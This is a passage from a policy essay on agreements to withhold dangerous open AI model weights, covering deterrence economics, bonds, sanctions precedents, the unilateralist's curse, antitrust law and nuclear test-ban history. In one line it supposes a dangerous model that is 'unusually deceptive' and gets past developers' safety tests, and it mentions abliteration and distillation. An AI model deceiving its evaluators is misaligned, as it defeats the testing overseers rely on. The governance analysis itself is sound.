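The existing record provides little evidence by this standard. Astra was dangerous and valuable, but OpenAI was preparing to host it, not to publish its weights. Meta's decision on Muse Wonder did concern weights, but Meta had other reasons to keep the model closed. DeepSeek has promised both to stay committed to open weights and to withhold models that lack a safety margin, but it has not yet had to choose publicly between the two promises.

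An untested pledge can still make a company prepare for a decision, even if nobody knows how the company will decide. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, in use by May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The other parties would be wise to give an outsider a veto over the release decision itself before the first profitable and dangerous model exists, while the developer still has little to lose by agreeing.

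## Penalties for a release that cannot be undone

An outsider's veto works only if the developer obeys it. Whoever holds the weights can upload them even if trustees, a panel or a court forbids it, so an agreement also needs penalties that make disobeying worse for the developer than complying.

### What it takes to deter a breach

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay that first appeared in 1968, treats a would-be offender as someone weighing a gamble. Suppose a breach brings a gain *g*, and the offender pays a penalty *f* with probability *p*. An offender who cares only about the average result will hold back if

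*p* × *f* > *g*.

If publishing a withheld model would gain a developer $2 billion in new investment and customers, and there is a 30% chance that it would have to pay a penalty, the penalty must exceed about $6.7 billion ($2 billion / 0.3) to deter publication. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum fine is $30 million. A 30% chance of paying that is an expected loss of $9 million, less than 0.5% of the gain.

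At those odds, a 3% fine would deter only companies with a turnover above about $222 billion. Amazon's turnover is well above that, but that of start-ups such as Moonshot is far below it.

The 30% is the product of the chances that somebody notices the release, establishes that the agreement forbade it, and collects the money. Somebody will almost certainly notice, because the release is public. If these chances are 99%, 75% and 40%, they multiply to about 30%. Perfect detection would hardly change the result, but doubling the chance of collection to 80% would cut the necessary penalty to about $3.4 billion.

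Becker also asked whether the certainty or the severity of a penalty deters more. Doubling the chance of a penalty while halving its size leaves the average loss unchanged, but an offender who likes risk will find the more certain penalty worse. Studies Becker cites of seven serious crimes in American states found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. A start-up whose investors hope for one enormous success probably has a similar taste for risk.

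Catching few offenders and punishing them harshly is of little use for open-weight releases, because catching the offender is already cheap and a harsh enough fine soon exceeds what the company owns. The approach can save a government money elsewhere, since police are expensive and a fine only moves money from one party to another.

### Harm beyond a company's means

A company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. By the same reasoning, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

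An earlier paper gives this a simple formula. In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company has assets *y*, could cause harm *h*, and would face a lawsuit with probability *q*. It takes as much care as if the harm were only

*q* × min(*h*, *y*).

A developer with $1 billion in assets can lose at most $1 billion in a suit, even if its model could do $100 billion of damage. If a suit has a 30% chance of succeeding, the developer's expected liability is $300 million. It would then be as careful as if the possible harm were 0.3% of the actual amount.

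Damages are also owed only if the harm occurs. If there is a 1% chance that the published weights lead to the disaster, the developer's expected payment is $3 million. A $1 billion fine for publishing, with the same 30% chance of collection, has an expected cost of $300 million, which is a hundred times as much but still well short of the $2 billion gain. The chance of a successful suit may also be far below 30%, because victims of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attackers used.

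Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether rules set in advance or damages paid after harm work better. Two of them, the offender's inability to pay in full and its chance of escaping a suit, strongly favour rules for dangerous weights. The third, knowledge of the risk, normally favours damages because a developer knows its own model best, but shared testing reduces that advantage. The fourth, administrative cost, also favours damages, since testers must examine many harmless models to find a dangerous one. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained.

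In the 1983 model, combining rules with liability is usually best, but liability adds nothing once a company's assets or its chances of being sued are low enough. Amazon could therefore reasonably face both, while a small start-up's incentive to be careful would have to come almost entirely from the rule.

The model assumes that nobody can begin the activity without first meeting the standard. That is roughly true of a nuclear plant, which cannot open unnoticed without a licence, but not of open weights, which a developer can upload in an afternoon. A rule against publishing therefore still depends on a penalty, or on somebody who can stop the upload.

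Governments could require developers to insure against the harm. Shavell found that this works if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one that might lose everything. Insurers of open weights would need access to the tests run with safeguards off, and few could interpret them. A minimum asset requirement would be easier to check, but it would shut out small, careful developers, including most university groups.

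### Why a punisher is tempted to relent

Daily fines can make a company switch off a closed model, but they cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights. After such a release, a government must therefore decide whether to spend resources on a punishment that will not undo it.

Some punishments also hurt people other than the offender. Becker measured this by comparing a punishment's cost to society with its cost to the offender. A fine costs society almost nothing, because somebody receives the money. Imprisonment usually costs society more than it costs the prisoner, because the public also pays for guards and buildings. Cutting off a popular model is like imprisonment because it hurts the model's users as well as its developer. A government will find it hardest to keep up the penalties that hurt bystanders most.

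The usual reason to punish a release that cannot be undone is to deter the next developer. Suppose that punishing a breach does a government 2 units of harm, and that letting it pass would raise the chance of another breach from 10% to 30%. If another breach would do 20 units of harm, punishment prevents an expected loss of 4 units, which is more than the harm it does. But if the next developer would publish another model with the same dangerous ability, the additional harm might be only 2 units. Punishment would then prevent an expected loss of 0.4 units, and the government would do better not to punish. The case for deterrence is therefore strongest when people expect later models to be more dangerous than the one already released.

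Even a worthwhile punishment may not happen if several governments share the benefit. If the benefit of 4 were split evenly among four countries, each would gain 1 from the punishment, less than the 2 it would lose by imposing it. Each would therefore prefer that another country impose it.

Legislators can try to remove the temptation by making a penalty automatic, as the US Congress did for nuclear tests.

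### The automatic sanctions of 1998

The Glenn Amendment of 1994 requires economic and military sanctions against countries that engage in certain kinds of nuclear proliferation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. India set off five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with six tests at the end of the month (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*). The sanctions that followed ended American military sales and most government credit, and required the United States to oppose international loans that did not directly support basic human needs, according to a White House fact sheet.

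Congress made the first exception to the sanctions nine weeks after India's first test, when American farmers were about to lose customers. A law of 14 July 1998 exempted the financing of food and farm exports for a year (Medalia and Rennack, 1998, *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*). In October, Congress authorized the president to waive many of the other sanctions for a year, but not the military ones.

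On 6 November, less than six months after the tests, the Clinton administration announced that it would use that authority. It cited both countries' moratoriums on testing, their promises to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and their commitments to strengthen export controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Waives Many Test-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*. Congress later let the president waive the sanctions indefinitely. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although neither country had signed the treaty.

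Pakistan had some reason to expect this. An earlier law, the Pressler Amendment, banned most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that the country had no nuclear device. President George H. W. Bush could not certify this in October 1990, so the ban took effect, but Congress exempted most economic aid in 1995 (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000).

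Making the penalty automatic solved half of the problem, because no president had to decide to impose it. But Congress could still change the law, and a sanction that continues for years gives politicians repeated chances to relent. The United States also gained something by easing the sanctions. India and Pakistan could not take back their tests, but they promised not to hold more in return for relief. A developer that has published one dangerous model can likewise offer restraint over the next, for instance by giving outside trustees a veto over its release. If that offer earns the developer relief, however, other developers will see how lightly it was punished.

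### Money deposited in advance

A penalty that takes effect all at once is harder to soften later. Under a bond, the developer deposits money with a third party when it joins the agreement and forfeits the money if it publishes weights it was required to withhold. Nobody has to collect from a developer in another country, and softening the penalty would mean returning money the third party already holds.

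In the earlier example, a bond removes the 40% chance of collection from the calculation. The remaining chances, 99% and 75%, multiply to about 74%, so the bond has to exceed $2.7 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for a fine. If a panel has already ruled that the developer must withhold the model, whether publication was a breach is mostly settled, and a bond of a little over $2 billion is enough.

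A $2.7 billion bond is still a huge deposit for a company with $1 billion in annual revenue. If the company could have earned eight percentage points more by investing that money elsewhere, the bond costs it about $215 million a year. However, the developer would need to deposit the full amount only while it held a model above the threshold. The bond could also be smaller for a developer that sells hosted access, because it gains only the value that publishing adds beyond hosting. If that added value is $500 million, a bond of about $670 million would be enough. A wealthy parent company or a bank could also guarantee the payment, which would give it its own reason to monitor the developer.

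Whoever holds the deposit may be tempted to keep it. In a 1983 paper on using hostages to support business deals, the economist Oliver Williamson observed that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the one his rival would less like to keep, because the best hostage is valuable to the giver and useless to the holder. Money is valuable to both, so a government holding a foreign company's deposit might look for a breach when its budget was short. The parties could avoid this by sending forfeited money to a recipient the holder does not control, such as a fund that pays volunteers to repair software.

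A bond does not constrain a developer that never signs the agreement. But if a developer refused to deposit the money, the other parties would at least have a warning while the weights were still private.

### Evidence that threats work before the act

Once imposed, American sanctions stopped ongoing nuclear weapons programmes in only three of 22 cases (14%), according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). They failed against South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, among others.

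The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that this count misses most of the successes. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examined countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that, since the late 1970s, the threat of sanctions had deterred states from starting a programme. Leaders who expected sanctions to hurt never began. Those who went ahead had mostly decided that they could withstand sanctions, so imposing them seldom changed their minds. Fuhrmann compares counting only imposed sanctions to judging speed limits by the number of tickets, while ignoring the drivers who slowed down.

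The threat of US sanctions deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes if it was credible and if the state depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. The threat became credible when Congress wrote penalties into law in the 1970s. After 1980, the only countries that still started a programme were Iran and Iraq, which depended very little on the United States, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. The exceptions, South Korea and Taiwan, fit the argument fairly well. Both were highly dependent but had begun their programmes before the threat was credible, and both gave way under pressure.

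The evidence has weaknesses, partly because nobody can directly observe a programme that a country never started. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that supplier countries began restricting nuclear exports in the same years, which makes the effect of American threats hard to isolate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both still find the main claim about sanctions convincing.

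In a later CNAS commentary, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller stresses a third condition, that a country must be able to avoid the penalty by complying. A government that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in return for relief from sanctions, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying with a nuclear deal.

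Much of this should carry over from states seeking nuclear weapons to companies releasing model weights. The penalty needs to be in place before a developer has trained the model, because by release day the developer has already decided what penalties it can bear. Penalties could also be deterring other developers even if nearly every developer that is penalized publishes again. Companies may be easier to deter than states, since a state may want nuclear weapons for its survival, while a developer mostly wants money and customers.

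The United States had time to correct Taiwan's belief that it could escape sanctions because a weapons programme takes years. Publishing a model's weights takes hours, so any such correction has to come while the developer is still training or testing the model. Unlike Taiwan, a company can also escape penalties by going bankrupt, moving its staff to a new firm, or finding a government willing to cover its losses.

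### Which penalties cross borders

Dependence varies from one developer to another, so no single penalty suits them all.

| Penalty | Whom it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | Developers with sales or assets in Europe | Too small to deter most start-ups |
| Forfeited bond | Any developer that has paid in | Expensive, and needs consent |
| Loss of chips or cloud access | Developers that rely on suppliers in participating countries | Weak against a company already cut off |
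| Exclusion from shared findings | Any member of the agreement | Small, and may reduce safety |
| Personal liability | Managers and owners within reach of a participating country's courts | A home government may protect them |
| Ban on using the model | Users, hosts and cloud companies in the country that bans it | Misses existing copies and hurts users |

Losing chips or cloud access could hurt a developer far more than a fine, because the developer could not train its next model on time. But the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, and it cannot threaten to remove access it already denies. Pakistan was in a similar position in 1998, because the Pressler restrictions had already cut off much of its American aid. Offering access as a reward would restore some leverage. Miller considers inducements less effective than sanctions, but Coe replies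 that offers to France and Pakistan failed because both expected the benefits whatever they did. A reward of chips would have to end promptly after a breach.

The other members would probably follow through on excluding a developer from shared findings, because exclusion is easy to impose and does them little harm. They should still share warnings about new ways to misuse the developer's model, since a developer that has just published a dangerous model especially needs them. It would be safer to take away early access to other members' test methods or a vote on the agreement's rules.

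Personal penalties are not limited by what a company can pay. Shavell observed that the fear of prison can restrain people whom the risk of losing their assets would not, though prison is costly to society. He also suggested extending liability to others who control the company, such as a parent corporation. An engineer who might face charges has a reason to refuse an order to upload the weights. But China and the United States have no extradition treaty, so an American indictment would do little more than restrict a Chinese executive's travel.

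### The American debate over banning Chinese models

In July 2026, Washington was considering a ban on Chinese AI models. On 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter defending open weights, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list of signatories, although TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed too. In the letter, the companies warned against "premature restrictions" that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", as quoted by Su (2026) in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an opinion piece in China's state-run Global Times. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’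 of open-weight models*, reports that the companies feared such restrictions would also push more users towards Chinese systems.

That fear makes most sense for restrictions on American open models. A ban on Chinese ones would push American users away from Chinese models, while users elsewhere could still choose freely. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, regardless of who made the models.

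A ban could work on most American users, as MacCarthy has argued, but it is a much weaker penalty on the developer. Moonshot gives its weights away, so it would mainly lose American income from its hosted service and licences. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $1 billion and earns 15% of that in the United States. A three-year ban would cost it $450 million in sales, less than a quarter of the $2 billion gain in the earlier example, even if the ban were certain. American businesses with products built on the model would have to replace it, and they would press Congress for exemptions, as the farmers did in 1998.

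A ban on all Chinese models would also fail Miller's third condition. If Moonshot expects to lose the American market because it is Chinese, it gains nothing there by withholding a dangerous model. The White House was meanwhile accusing China of stealing from Anthropic, which suggests some of the pressure for a ban had little to do with what any developer had published. A ban would deter more if it applied only to developers that had broken a stated release rule, covered their later hosted services as well as the published weights, and ended on stated terms.

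China's government is best placed to punish a Chinese developer, because it can reach the developer's staff, bank accounts and data centres without anyone else's cooperation. In the earlier example, if Beijing's help raised the chance of collection from 40% to 95%, the penalty needed would fall from $6.7 billion to about $2.8 billion. American and European courts have the same advantage over Amazon and Mistral. An agreement should therefore make each government responsible for punishing its own developers, and reserve bonds and trade penalties for cases where a government refuses.

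## Getting enough developers to join

Pledges and penalties affect only the developers that have joined an agreement. If nine developers withhold a dangerous model and a tenth publishes a similar one, anyone can download it, including the criminals the other nine were worried about. The tenth developer may have looked at similar evidence and honestly concluded that its model was safe.

### The most optimistic developer decides

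*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, and each judges independently whether the action would do more good than harm. Even if the action is harmful, some members will overestimate its value, and only one of them has to go ahead. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased and the group's average estimate is accurate, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate.

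Suppose *N* developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it is about 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example of irreversible publication. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and printed it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

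*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. A company that sells closed models could use it this way against any open-weight rival. The curse is also no reason to withhold a safe model. If a release would do good, it helps that one confident developer can go ahead while the others hesitate.

Developers could correct for the unilateralist's curse themselves, as *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each member of a group should be. With four members, each should act only if the action's estimated value exceeds zero by at least the typical error in such estimates. With two members, about half that margin is enough. But this correction works only if developers know roughly how many others could publish,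 and if they care about the common good. A developer that expects to profit from publishing has a reason to be less cautious.

### Shared errors and shared evidence

The 40% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently. In practice they use similar tests, so if one misjudges a model, others are likely to misjudge it too. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten is unusually deceptive, and each developer has a 41% chance of misjudging it. For each of the other nine, the chance is 1%. Each developer's average error is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten developers publishes falls to about 19%. If all ten developers rely on exactly the same test, it falls to 5%.

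Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make it harder for developers to correct one another. The table shows the percentage chance that somebody publishes a dangerous model when any developer can publish alone and when at least six of the ten must judge the model safe.

| How the developers' errors are related | Any one can publish | Six of ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | About 0.0003% |
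| Partly shared | 19% | 1.8% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

A joint decision helps a lot if the developers have tested the model in different ways, but it doesn't help if they have all copied one test. An agreement should therefore let testers work separately and then combine their results. Sharing evidence can also make each developer more accurate. If it halved each developer's chance of error to 2.5%, the 40% chance that at least one of them errs would fall to 22%, even without a joint decision.

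Requiring all ten to agree would block too many safe models. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one would block about 40% of safe models. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides.

### Which developers matter

An agreement can be worth having even if some developers don't join. Suppose eight of the ten developers accept joint rulings that are almost never wrong, and two stay outside. If the two outsiders are as careful as before, the chance that any developer mistakenly publishes a dangerous model falls from 40% to about 10%. But if one outsider will publish whatever it trains, the eight members' caution only delays the release of a dangerous model. Getting the least cautious of the capable developers to join therefore matters more than how many join.

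An outsider may also distil a member's model without the member's consent, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. So if a member withholds a model's weights but sells access to it, an outsider may still copy some of the model's abilities and release them in an open-weight model. One member can't prevent this alone, because an outsider that loses access to its model can distil a similar one from another company.

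### Joining only if others do

A developer that fears being the only one to hold back can make its pledge conditional. Anthropic did this in a 2026 essay on AI systems that design their successors, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A conditional pledge protects the developer, but it also means the developer can take credit for a promise it never expects to have to keep. The pledge means more if it names the rivals, the date, and the organisation that will check.

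Two developers could each wait for the other to sign first. They can avoid this by each leaving a signed copy with a third party, which puts the agreement into force once it has both.

If an agreement takes effect only once every important rival has signed, each of them has a veto. If six developers each have an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all six sign is only 26%. Requiring any five raises the chance to 66%, but a sixth that doesn't sign can still publish its weights. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty named the states that had to ratify it, and it is not in force because some of them haven't.

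A minimum participation rule can specify how much of an activity the members must account for, instead of naming them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer took effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. For open weights, the rule might require the developers of, say, four of the five strongest open-weight models of the past year, because a rule that only required ten companies could be met by ten that had never trained a dangerous model.

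Benefits reserved for members can attract developers who would otherwise stay out, but staying out becomes more profitable as the agreement grows. Suppose each member's restraint gives an outsider $50 million a year in extra business. With three members, the outsider gains $150 million a year by staying out, so a benefit worth $200 million a year would persuade it to join. With nine members, it gains $450 million a year, and the same benefit would not be enough.

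An agreement works better if the benefit of joining also grows with each new member. The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in the gases with non-members, so each new member made staying out more expensive. Countries in a release agreement could accept one another's test reports as permission to sell AI services to hospitals and government offices. Each country that joined would then enlarge the market members could reach with a single report.

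### Exit clauses

An exit clause lets a member stop withholding its weights if an outsider publishes a comparable model, which makes joining less risky.

The same clause can also make the agreement collapse. Suppose an outsider publishes a dangerous model, and the agreement's five members differ in how many rival releases they will tolerate. The first will publish once one rival has, the second once two have, and so on up to the fifth. The outsider's release leads the first member to publish, which leads the second to publish, until all five have left. If the second member had waited for three rivals to publish, only the first would have left. Small differences in the members' tolerance can therefore determine whether the agreement survives.

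A member that expects an exit may also prepare its weights for upload, and its rivals may take those preparations as a sign that the agreement is starting to collapse. A member that wants to leave could even help an outsider publish.

A clause that let members publish only models no more dangerous than the outsider's, like the exception to an absolute threshold, would avoid much of this problem. All their other duties would continue. In the example, the first member could release a model only as dangerous as the outsider's, which would not give the second a reason to publish a more dangerous one.

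According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that democratic countries could slow AI development in general only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise China would pull ahead. For open weights, that limit would allow no delay, because in early December 2026 the best American open-weight model was nearly three months behind the best Chinese one.

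### Four chief executives in one day

Amodei's remark came from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a 12 September essay that proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay or its general direction.

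Berkowitz noted that the four had yet to agree on what "slow" meant, and that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they really wanted to win favourable regulation or influence the election. On 29 September technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Amodei has since said that the accord favoured steps similar to embedded evaluators.

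Little of this concerned open weights. The four companies' strongest models are closed, and the statements were about how fast to build models, not which ones to publish. If the four companies slowed down, open-weight developers that learn from closed models might slow down too, or they might catch up.

### When holding back together is illegal

Nine days after the statements, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit against the four companies. The suit claims that they coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

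Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development looks very like an agreement to limit output.

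An agreement to withhold weights restricts members less than a pause, since they can go on selling access to the model. A court might still find it more suspicious than a pause, because the companies would have jointly stopped giving the weights away while continuing to charge for access.

A court may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

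In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pauses and named competition law as a major obstacle to it. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, and other developers would stop work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. Felstead grades the legal risk of several versions:

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
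- If developers formally promise one another to pause, a court could treat the promise as illegal in itself.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.

The features that make a scheme effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A release agreement could avoid part of this problem because a failed test has to stop only the model that failed it. If each developer made its promise separately to a government institute, no company's release would depend on a rival's results.

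Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty contains a similar prohibition, but Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that benefit consumers. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines cooperation on AI under both provisions and suggests ways to reduce the conflict. The EU's competition chief has since argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

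### Legal protection in 2026

American companies have less official guidance than they used to on collaborating with competitors. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on the subject, which dated from 2000. They opened a public inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The uncertainty discourages cooperation. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, testified that antitrust worries had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

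A bill that two senators and two representatives introduced on 23 July would protect companies that cooperate to reduce certain AI risks, including the risk that AI helps people with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to an article in Just Security, the bill would cover coordinated delays in releasing a model. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any delay and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. The article's writers support the bill and belong to a group that advised its sponsors.

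For open weights, "only" could be hard to prove, because a developer that withholds a model's weights may also sell more hosted access. The bill also seems better suited to cooperation among American companies than to an agreement with Chinese ones, since one of the risks it lists is the theft or weaponisation of AI by China.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for more than this: a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, also from Law360). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

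Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One said industries have long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing law already lets companies coordinate on safety more than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

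Guidance would help with shared testing, where the legal risk is fairly low. It would be a weak basis for joint withholding because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at stated thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but that Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. The same reasoning supports an agreement between governments that each writes into its own law, though this would take longer than a deal between companies.

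### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed a joint declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The next day, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six countries and ten companies. The official list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

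The companies that signed include Mistral, Microsoft and OpenAI, which publish weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes Amazon, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Therefore, most of the developers that a release agreement would need are missing.

The declaration also requires little of developers who publish weights. They acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, "including abliteration", and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they do not promise to withhold anything. They also commit to being able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies that others have downloaded. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

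It could still be useful for testing. The signatories agreed to develop common evaluation methods and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. If developers that hadn't signed also used the repository, they would be less likely to misjudge a dangerous model.

The White House has not shown this kind of openness. Stan noted that it generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its talks on the review framework. Companies have less reason to sign up to a rule they had no part in writing.

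### China's two aims

China's government could bring in more of the leading open-weight developers than anyone else. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness", and in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers took the first statement as a promise to keep publishing strong models, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they overlooked the second. China's rules on generative AI treat development and security as equally important, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them for open weights.

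The Chinese government can stop the country's companies from publishing a model, by law or by other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China goodwill and customers abroad.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely and the largest models need very expensive hardware. He thinks officials are more likely to act when cyberattacks using open models threaten Chinese interests. Chinese hospitals and power companies also run software with flaws that such a model could find, so Beijing has its own reason to want tests before release. DeepSeek's new policy gives Beijing a domestic example to build on.

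A Chinese review would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. Suppose four of the ten developers in the earlier example had to get one government's approval, and that government was as likely to misjudge a model as any of them. There would then be seven independent judgements instead of ten, and the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 40% to 30%. It would fall further if Chinese and foreign testers shared their evidence. China and the United States have so far agreed to a more limited step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

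## Lessons from the nuclear test bans

Rival governments have bargained before over a similar act, nuclear testing. A nuclear test, like the publication of a model's weights, happens at a definite moment, is usually detectable by others, and cannot be undone. A country that tests a new warhead keeps what it learned, regardless of any later penalty.

At least eight countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions, according to the Arms Control Association (2025), and the United States carried out over half of them. Governments have made four main attempts to limit testing.

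| Agreement | What it forbade | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958–61 | All tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space | In force since 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | American and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
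| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Not in force |

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield, or explosive power, of about 15 kilotons.

### A moratorium that nobody could check

In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government announced its own halt and set its own terms. There was no signed agreement, and no inspector could visit a test site.

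Those terms soon diverged. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by the spring of 1961. This let Khrushchev argue that a Western power had been testing all along.

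In July 1961 Khrushchev privately told his weapons scientists to prepare a series of tests for the autumn, while his diplomats went on negotiating. Moscow announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and exploded the first device two days later. By early November the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of a 50-megaton bomb that remains the largest man-made explosion.

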